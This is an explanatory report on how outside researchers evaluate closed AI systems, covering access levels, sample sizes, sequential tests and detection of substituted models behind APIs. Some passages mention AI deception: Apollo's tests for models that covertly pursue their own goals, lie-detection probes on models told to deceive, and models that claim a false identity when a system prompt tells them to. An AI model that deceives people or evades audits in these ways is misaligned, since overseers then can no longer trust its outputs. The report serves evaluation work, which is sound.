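# How outside researchers evaluate closed AI systems without access to internal ground truth

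## What an outside evaluator can see and what is missing

Outside evaluators of closed AI systems check a developer's claims without the developer's own evidence. They usually have an account and a budget for queries, but the developer keeps the model, the training data and the records of how staff built and tested them.

A model is a trained neural network with a fixed layout (its architecture) and a very large set of numbers (its weights) that determine how it turns an input into an output. A system is a model plus the safety filters, standing instructions and user interface that a company puts around it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls a model closed when people can reach it only through controlled interfaces and cannot download its weights. The interface may be a chat product or an API (application programming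 interface), through which a customer's software sends text to the model and receives its output. Each request goes to an endpoint, the network address through which a provider serves the model, and the person who sent it sees only the response.

A company can keep its weights private and still publish a good deal about how it made them, but few do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which revised its indicators and added companies between the two years. But some of it reflects reduced disclosure, as when AI21 Labs disclosed its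 training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

### Ground truth and the kinds of claim

Ground truth is the fact that would settle a claim. Where it can be found depends on the developer's claim, as these invented examples show.

| Kind of claim | Example | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | "We did not train on this newspaper's archive." | The full list of training documents |
| Performance | "The model solves 80% of these programming problems." | The logs of the test run, and a record of whether the problems were in the training data |
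| Behaviour | "The model does not help users make weapons." | The system's responses to every request it could receive |
| Model identity | "This endpoint serves version 2." | The provider's record of which weights answered each request |
| Company conduct | "We tested for dangerous abilities before release." | Internal test reports, messages and launch decisions |

The claims depend on one another. A high score means less if the model saw the test questions during training, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. A score also applies only to the model that was tested, and the model behind an endpoint can change. According to *LLMbench* (2026), providers routinely update weights, safety filters and request-routing rules without changing the version name. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier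 AI Auditing* that some providers switch to weaker or compressed models when their servers are overloaded, without notifying the evaluator.

Even the developer lacks the full ground truth about a system's behaviour. The weights and filters determine how the system responds, but nobody can run every possible input. The facts about a company's conduct exist in files that outsiders rarely see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR did not have the results themselves.

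When evaluators cannot access the ground truth, they look for a proxy ground truth, which is something they can observe from outside and use in place of the missing fact. They must also estimate the proxy's error. For example, if a model recites several pages of an obscure novel word for word, evaluators who cannot see the list of training data can use the recitation as evidence that the novel was on it.

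### Four kinds of access

The usual vocabulary comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies it to AI and adds a category for evidence outside the model.

With **black-box access**, the evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough to sample the system's behaviour and performance with test sets, hand-written attempts to defeat the safeguards, and automated searches for harmful prompts that need no knowledge of the internals. The evaluator cannot directly check what data the model was trained on, which weights are running, or how the company behaves. The evaluator also cannot see the system's separate parts, and so cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that blocked the request. How much black-box testing can establish is disputed.

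**Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, most often token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each candidate before it picks one. If a model would answer "yes" to a question 3% of the time, a black-box evaluator must ask hundreds of times to estimate that figure, while an evaluator with token probabilities may read it from a single response. Token probabilities make measurements more precise, but they don't include a list of the training data or any company records.

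Ordinary API customers have been losing access to token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tracks the change by model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens. GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned at most five, and only in some configurations. Google offered 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew the feature from Gemini 3.0 Pro onward. Anthropic's Claude models have never offered it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) notes that the APIs of most widely deployed models expose token probabilities at best.

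**White-box access** gives the evaluator the model's weights, architecture and activations (the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an output). The evaluator can then calculate which small change to an input would most alter the response, search the activations for signs of hidden knowledge, or train the model further to bring out abilities it does not normally show. Even with this access, a dispute over training data may stay open, because the weights do not list the documents used in training. The evaluator also cannot tell from the weights whether the public endpoint runs the same ones.

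**Outside-the-box access** covers documents, training data, source code, logs and conversations with staff. If the files are genuine and complete, an evaluator can use them to examine the training list, the serving records and the company's decisions, which the other three kinds of access do not cover. Outside-the-box access does not include the model, so an evaluator with no other access cannot test the system's behaviour.

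Authors define these levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning (further training on examples the evaluator chooses) as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box access when it uses an ordinary training method, and Brundage and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access. The chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, is black-box material in one scheme and grey-box material in another. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" differently, for the logs, prompts and stored documents of a business that deploys another company's model. Such a business may know exactly what its AI assistant told a client but nothing about the probabilities behind it. A reader of an evaluation therefore needs a list of what the evaluator had access to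 as well as the label.

### Who evaluates, and with what access

Academic researchers mostly get the same access as customers, sometimes for free. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offered AI access to academic or nonprofit researchers in September 2026. The programmes mainly gave out credits for queries, user accounts or computing time, and six did not state how long the access would last. More credits allow a larger sample, but the access remains black-box. CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, sampled research papers for *The Use of Open Models in Research* and found that the researchers in them who used closed models did almost nothing but prompt them. Even prompting has carried a risk. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) warned that developers might suspend the accounts of people who ran evaluations.

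A few nonprofits get more access. METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, have worked with models before release, and developers have sometimes shown evaluators the chain of thought or given them access to versions with fewer safeguards. The terms vary by model. Commenters on the forum post *Model access for third parties* reported in mid-2026 that OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, while Apollo had no access to a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable without the filters that restrict AI research. Time is also short. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Some nonprofits have since placed embedded evaluators,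 who work on the developer's premises and systems under agreed terms.

Government institutes have tested the widest range of unreleased models. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers. These institutes also depend on permission. The US government had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, but dropped the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

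Paid contractors work for the developer they assess. They are part of a small field of private evaluators that includes specialist firms such as Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity. Brundage and colleagues found that contracts in this field are usually confidential and that developers do not always name the evaluators they use. Ordinary users have access only to the product, but there are many of them, and they run into failures that nobody thought to test for.

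*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes broader access, with trusted third parties typically having grey-box access and regulators having grey-box or white-box access. Brundage and colleagues, including staff of METR and Apollo, wrote in January 2026 that most evaluators had only black-box access, and that evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. Their account fits the known cases better, while Vadlamani and colleagues describe something closer to a division of labour that might exist. Evaluators can also test only the models a company lets them reach. According to *Model access for third parties*, almost no outsiders could use the most powerful internal models in late June 2026.

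### False positives, false negatives and power

An evaluator with limited access has to rely on samples, but can calculate how often they will lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives a harmful answer to at most 1% of a certain kind of request. An evaluator draws 100 such requests at random, sends each one once, and decides beforehand to dispute the claim if four or more answers are harmful.

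If the true rate is exactly 1%, chance will still produce four or more harmful answers about 2% of the time. This is a false positive, meaning the test shows a problem where there is none. An evaluator who ran this test on 50 developers, all with a true rate of 1%, should expect to wrongly accuse about one of them.

If the true rate is 3%, three times what the developer stated, the test catches this only about 35% of the time. The other 65% of the time, it gives a false negative, meaning that it misses a real problem. The chance of catching a real problem is the test's statistical power, which depends on the size of the problem and the size of the sample. At a true rate of 5%, the same 100 requests have a power of about 74%. With 400 requests and a threshold of nine harmful answers, the power against a true rate of 3% rises to about 85%, while the false positive rate stays near 2%.

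Rate limits, the caps a provider sets on how many requests an account may send, affect what an evaluation can show. Charnock and colleagues warn that these caps may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. They also use "false negative" and "false positive" in a broader sense, for dangerous abilities that an evaluator overlooks or overestimates. These errors can come from poor prompts as easily as from a small sample.

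### Why a proxy often works in one direction only

An alarm from the 100-request test is much stronger evidence than a pass. If an evaluator initially considers true rates of 1% and 3% equally likely, an alarm raises the probability of the 3% rate from 50% to about 95%, because an alarm is about 19 times more likely at that rate. A pass lowers the probability only to about 40%, because the test passes most models, including bad ones. With 400 requests, a pass would lower it to about 13%, because the larger test would be more likely to detect the 3% rate.

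The same asymmetry holds for proxies that involve no counting. A model that recites pages of an obscure novel almost certainly had the text in its training data, if the evaluator has ruled out a live web search. The match does not show where the developer got the text, which could have come from a copy on another site. A model that fails to recite the novel may never have seen it, may have trained on it without memorising it, or may have a filter that blocks long quotations. Likewise in tests of ability, one correct solution to a hard problem shows that the model can solve it, if the answer was not available to copy. A failure may be due to a clumsy prompt or a safeguard.

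An outside evaluator can prove that a model is able to do something by getting it to do so once. One counterexample refutes a claim that the model never does something, but no number of clean trials can prove such a claim. Safety claims tend to take this second form, so an outsider is better placed to refute them than to confirm them. Clean trials can still put an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers. If 300 randomly drawn requests produce none, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% for requests of the kind sampled. Brundage and colleagues describe the same difficulty in penetration testing, where a company hires experts to break into its own computers. An easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, but if the hired team fails, a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

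## Turning a developer's claim into a test

Developers often word safety claims so loosely that no result could contradict them. The claim "Our assistant rarely gives dangerous medical advice" does not specify the version of the assistant, who is asking, what counts as dangerous, or how often "rarely" is. An evaluator who doesn't settle these points before sending queries can read almost any outcome as evidence for or against the claim.

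### From a vague claim to a testable one

A testable version might read: "When users ask version 2 of the assistant, on its default settings, for the dose of a prescription drug, fewer than 0.1% of its answers exceed the maximum on the drug's label." Before sending the first query, the evaluator writes down four things:

- The exact model and settings. These include the version, the date, the endpoint, any standing instructions, the temperature (which controls how much the answers vary) and whether the model can search the web.
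- The population of inputs. The evaluator needs a source of dose questions to sample from, such as a pharmacy's help line. Questions invented to trick the assistant form a different population.
- The threshold, with a rule for what counts as a failure. Here the threshold is 0.1%, and two graders with the drug's label should agree on every answer.
- The result that would refute the claim, stated as a number of failures in a number of queries.

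These details matter because a failure rate depends on the test procedure as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter grader or a more skilled questioner will find a higher failure rate in the same model.

Suppose the evaluator plans 3,000 queries. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, three failures are expected, and the probability of seven or more is only about 3%. Seven failures are therefore a reasonable threshold for disputing the claim, while zero failures would support it. Any result from one to six is inconclusive, and this will happen often. Even a model with half the claimed failure rate has only a 22% chance of producing no failures.

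In unclear cases, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If auditors presume that a system complies, they have to prove that it doesn't, and the developer gains nothing by giving them more data. Presuming that the system does not comply gives the developer a reason to supply evidence.

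One case study is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023 and requires a yearly bias audit of software that employers use to screen job applicants. The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not say whether the auditor should presume that the software is fair or that it is biased. Because a statistical test can reject a presumption but not confirm it, an auditor who correctly presumes that a hiring tool is fair cannot expect to get the significant result that the rules seem to demand.

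### How many queries a claim needs

If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent queries produce no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 queries, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. At higher rates, seeing no failures is less likely. An evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 queries can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

Statisticians shorten this calculation to the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3 divided by the number of trials when none of them fails. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A single failure in 3,000 queries raises the limit to about 0.16%, and the evaluator would need roughly 4,750 queries in total, with no further failures, to bring it back under 0.1%.

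The Clopper-Pearson interval is the usual exact method for any number of failures, and it gives a lower and an upper limit on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that for rare failures the lower limit is often zero. After 3,000 queries without a failure, a researcher therefore cannot tell a model that fails once in 2,000 queries from one that never fails.

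The number of queries needed to rule out a failure rate grows in proportion as the rate falls. Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes 29,956 queries without a failure, and ruling out 0.001% takes almost 300,000. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. If a model fails on 0.1% of queries, AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would show no failures about 59% of the time.

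These figures assume the queries are independent. Many test sets contain many variations of a few templates, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle others of the same template well. The standard correction divides the number of queries by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 queries carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

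The evaluator must also use the same unit of counting throughout. Kaur's example is the model card (a developer's published summary of a model) for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

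Even 3,000 independent queries without a failure support conclusions only about inputs like those sampled. If every question came from an English-language pharmacy help line, the 0.1% limit does not apply to questions in Portuguese, long conversations or people trying to defeat the safeguards. The failures could all involve kinds of input that are rare in the sample but that real users send daily. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Because that comparison covers ordinary use, the test prompts may still resemble real attacks, for which Kaur knew of no large public collection.

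*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how to report a clean result along with its limits. Its evaluation procedure raised no false signals in 20 components, which put an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, below the 20% tolerance set in advance. The paper applies this bound only to components like those it sampled and does not claim that the procedure has no false positives.

### Stopping early when queries are limited

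Sending all 3,000 queries wastes money if the first 50 already produce ten failures. But an evaluator cannot run an ordinary significance test after each answer and stop when the result looks convincing, because every test is another chance for a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an evaluator who keeps testing for long enough is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

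The evaluator can run the test as a series of bets. They start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet against the developer's claim, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after every answer, stop and reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20, and keep the false positive rate at or below 5%.

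Suppose the developer claims a failure rate of at most 1% and the evaluator suspects 5%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 5, because failures are five times as likely at the suspected rate. Each clean answer multiplies it by about 0.96, which is 95% divided by 99%. Three failures within the first 47 queries are enough to reject the claim.

Betting does not reduce the number of queries needed to confirm a very low failure rate. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator bets against rates of 0.1% and above, and each clean answer can multiply the stake by at most 1/0.999. Growing the stake 20-fold therefore still takes at least 2,995 clean answers. Early stopping saves the most queries when a model is much worse than its developer says.

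*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) compared a sequential test with a fixed sample on small neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The test checked whether the networks' rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points. It stopped when it found compliance or a violation, or after 4,000 queries without a verdict. When the true gap was about 17 points, it found the violation after 191 queries on average. When the gap was about 9 points, it needed 2,349 queries on average and reached the right answer in 75% of runs, while a fixed sample of 4,000 was right every time. Most of the sequential test's errors were failures to reach a verdict.

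Tests of whether a provider has swapped models show the same pattern. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a betting test needed about 28 queries on average to detect that 30% of requests were going to a different-sized model from the same family. When only the temperature setting differed, the test almost never reached a decision within 200 queries.

Evaluators can also find failures faster by using earlier answers to choose the next question. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, an auditor who already knew where a model was weak could prove the weakness in 15 to 25 observations, but auditors with poor search strategies often passed flawed models. A pass therefore supports a claim beyond the questions asked only if the auditor's strategy would have found an existing failure. A targeted search also cannot estimate the average failure rate, because it oversamples hard cases.

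For the same reason, an expert whose campaign consists of a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply, has run only one trial. Kaur recommends trying the same campaign on a model known to have the flaw. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a fixed test set used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If it succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of safety.

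### The dispute over black-box access

More queries improve a black-box test, but researchers disagree about how much such tests can reveal. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box evaluators find only the problems their prompts trigger, and that a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to those prompts without fixing the underlying flaw.

With white-box access, an evaluator can look for a flaw directly. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box evaluator can only collect conversations and look for flattery, while a white-box evaluator can check the model's activations for information about whether a user is conservative or liberal. Finding none would be stronger evidence against this flaw than any number of conversations without flattery, because the model would have no basis for tailoring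 its answers. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can also show whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

Cen and Alur, writing in the same year, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model. Developers can get very different models from the same data and procedure, so evidence about either does not establish how the finished model behaves, whereas the model's answers do. They therefore find black-box access the most flexible and least ambiguous kind. It also reveals few trade secrets, and auditors can reuse the same test when a developer changes the architecture.

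New York City's Local Law 144 concerns the rates at which a hiring tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. An auditor can estimate these rates from the tool's outputs, given a realistic set of applicants. The city's rules make such a set hard to obtain, and more access to the model would not help. Auditors must use records of past applicants where enough exist, and they may not infer an applicant's sex or ethnicity when it is missing.

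The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum and say it is not always sufficient, since it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices. Their claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice is less convincing, because a provider could give auditors different answers from those it gives customers. Cen and Alur's case is strong for claims about rates, but Casper and colleagues have the better argument for claims that a model lacks an ability or has no hidden flaw.

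### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much extra access helps an auditor. In their method, a researcher picks an audit task with known answers and trains a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. The researcher then varies three resources: how much of the model the probe can see, how many queries it gets, and how large the probe is, which stands in for computing power. Curves are then drawn through the combinations that perform equally well. If a curve runs from high access and few queries to low access and many queries, access and queries can substitute for each other.

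The three experiments included 64 runs for each combination of resources. The lowest level of access was the model's output. Higher levels added its raw scores or token probabilities, then its hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.

The probe estimated a model's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average outputs for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, which take five numbers and return a yes or no, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. On a scale from 0 to 1, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Full access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, since the gap can be calculated from outputs alone.

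The probe had to detect manipulated answers, in which a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The experiment used 1,500 small classifiers and 1 to 1,400 queries for each. The probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. With only the yes-or-no output, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the classifier's raw scores added 0.08 to the probe's score on average, access to the last hidden layer added 0.06, and access to the first hidden layer added 0.05. Extra queries helped only when the probe had access to more than the output, and only up to about 100 per model.

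The third experiment tested lie detection on four open-weight language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe was given 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model and classified each reply as a lie or not. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, it scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score rose to 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts therefore made up for most of the missing access, and for Mistral they could make up for all of it.

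The lie detectors did much worse on new kinds of lies. They were trained on models instructed to deceive, and with full access and all the data they scored 0.99 on such lies. They averaged 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying knowledge it had. More training data often lowered the scores on these other kinds, perhaps because the detectors learned details specific to the first kind.

The first two experiments provide little evidence about frontier models, the most capable systems. A hundred queries can cover much of what a classifier with five inputs might do, but only a tiny fraction of the conversations a language model might have. Goyal and colleagues could also train their probes on more than a thousand classifiers with known answers, whereas no auditor has a thousand frontier models to learn from. Their classifiers could not recognise a test and change their behaviour, and the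 simulated developer cheated in only one way. The contour charts show the best of the 64 runs, a result that an auditor with one attempt could not count on. The lie-detection experiment is closer to real audits, but its models are smaller than frontier systems and its lies come from a benchmark. The ranking of resources for each task is more likely to apply to frontier models than the numbers are.

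### The least access for each kind of claim

Supporting a claim may require more access than refuting it. The table gives the minimum access for each. Every row except the one on genuine answers assumes that the provider gives evaluators the same system as everyone else.

| Claim | Least access to refute it | Least access to support it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model does this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of this kind." | Black-box | Black-box, with about 3,000 clean, independent requests |
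| "The tool selects men and women at similar rates." | Black-box | Black-box, with a realistic set of applicants |
| "The model solves 80% of these problems." | Black-box | Black-box for the score; outside-the-box to rule out training on the problems |
| "The model never does this." | Black-box | None is enough for proof; white-box gives the strongest evidence |
| "The model lacks this ability." | Black-box | White-box, including fine-tuning, though not as proof |
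| "These are the model's real answers." | Grey-box, weakly, in tests on small classifiers | White-box, with many errors, in the same tests |
| "This endpoint serves version 2." | Black-box, if the versions behave differently | Outside-the-box, with serving records |
| "We did not train on this archive." | Black-box, if the model recites enough of it | Outside-the-box, with the full list of training data |
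| "We tested for dangerous abilities before release." | Outside-the-box | Outside-the-box |

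## Checking which model is being tested and re-running its scores

The evaluator of a closed system usually knows only the endpoint's name, and the provider can change everything behind the endpoint without renaming it.

### What can change behind an endpoint's name

A provider may quietly change a model to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how providers could substitute a smaller model from the same family, a model from another company or a compressed copy. Quantization, the usual form of compression, stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, which reduces the memory the model needs and slightly changes its answers. A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, so that most answers still come from the advertised one.

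Other changes are accidental. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic lowered the quality of Claude's answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic blamed the bugs alone and denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand or server load.

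The product around a model can also change while the model stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product, and that the weights and the API were unaffected. An evaluator who tested only the API in those weeks would have missed the problem.

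A paper that used a "shadow API" may report results for a model that its authors never used. These services resell access to closed models without documenting where they send the requests, often in countries that the developers do not serve. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals who did not disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17.

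Asking the model for its name does not help much. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to identify themselves. The models usually gave their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or compression produced a reliable answer. When the researchers gave the models a standing instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama, most of their answers followed it.

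### Comparing two sets of answers

Evaluators get better evidence from a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted it to language models. One set of answers comes from the endpoint and the other from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model that the evaluator runs. The procedure has four steps:

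1. Fix the prompts. The main experiment used 25, each asking the model to continue a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages.
2. Send every prompt about 10 times to the endpoint and 10 times to the reference, with the same temperature and length limit. Repetition matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token.
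4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets and measure the distance again, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

The distance in step 3 is called the maximum mean discrepancy. It is calculated as

*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × *S*(reference, endpoint),

where *S* is the average similarity between answers from the two sources in brackets. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 14, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 11. The distance is then 12 + 14 − 22 = 4. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

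Shuffling the labels shows how large a distance chance alone can produce. If the endpoint serves the reference model, the labels are interchangeable, so the real distance should look like the shuffled ones. If the real distance is 4 and only 8 of 1,000 shuffles reach it, the p-value is 0.008. An evaluator who set the threshold at 0.01 beforehand would report a difference.

At a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). Power varied greatly between models. The test detected 8-bit compression every time in Llama-3 70B but only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false positive rate. The distance measure compares each position separately, so two models that combine words differently can have a distance of zero.

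In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than $1. Because running a model at 16-bit precision is common, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and 16-bit versions. They flagged 11 of the 31, including all four from Perplexity. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

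A failed test shows that outputs differ, but not why or whether the answers got worse. Larger distances between outputs correlated only moderately with larger gaps in coding accuracy (*R*² = 0.39). Passing is also weak evidence that a model is unmodified, since Together AI passed every test even though it had disclosed that it quantized models. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its three researchers, co-founded Together AI, and states that no tested provider saw the results before publication.

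### Honest variation and partial substitution

Providers that serve the advertised model also change its answers when they choose a different temperature, penalise repeated words or add a system prompt, usually without documenting it. An evaluator who treats every difference as evidence of a substituted model will wrongly accuse some of these providers. But if the evaluator raises the threshold to allow for these settings, the test will miss providers that use another model for only a fraction of their answers.

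*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes a change of settings, which shifts a whole batch of answers, from partial substitution, which adds a few odd answers to an otherwise normal batch. The evaluator runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. The evaluator then finds the temperature at which the batch looks typical overall and counts the answers that are still over three standard deviations more surprising than expected. The threshold for this count comes from running the claimed model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

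In simulated audits of 200 requests, 10% of which went to a substitute model, *API-TAIL*'s method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, given the same allowance for honest variation, never detected a 10% swap in the settings where the two were compared. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings, *API-TAIL*'s method never detected a 10% swap and detected a 25% swap only 7% of the time.

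The highest false alarm rate on 26 real endpoints was 6.9%. That figure depends on a proxy for ground truth. The researchers had no serving records, so they classified the endpoints as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short test of the endpoints' settings.

Researchers can also tell models apart by what they do instead of what they write. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often models choose each of several software tools in fixed situations. It distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in its experiments. Such a test may suit AI agents, which spend much of their time calling tools, but it still needs a reference to compare with.

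### Closed models have no public reference

*API-TAIL* works only if the evaluator has the claimed model's weights. For a closed model, outsiders can compare a reseller with the developer's official endpoint, or compare an endpoint with its own past answers. These comparisons show whether two services differ or whether one has changed, but not which weights the developer is running.

Zhang and colleagues made the first comparison on 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three resellers. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial where the model behind each endpoint was known, LLMmap flagged correctly labeled endpoints as mismatches 3% of the time. At that rate, one would expect fewer than one false alarm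 among 24 endpoints, though the trial included only three correctly labeled ones.

The mismatches do not all look like fraud. Two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model that would be much cheaper to run. But one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and one sold as GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o. Those swaps would not save a reseller money, so they may be fingerprinting errors or careless routing. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence that a model was substituted, but do not infer that the reseller intended to deceive anyone.

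A matching fingerprint did not guarantee the same performance either. The endpoints sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model at all three resellers, but they answered only about 37% of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own endpoint. The experiments do not show why. An evaluator who checked only the fingerprint would have accepted these endpoints and published the lower scores.

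*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also compares resellers with reference endpoints, for models including GPT and Claude. When a reseller mixes models, the paper's method estimates the share of requests that go to the substitute. The method's false positive rate is defined for endpoints with the reference configuration, so an honest reseller with different settings could still fail the test.

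### Watching one endpoint over time

For the second comparison, the evaluator saves an endpoint's answers and compares later answers with them. To do this, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, requested one token each time and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour windows and flagged only very large changes.

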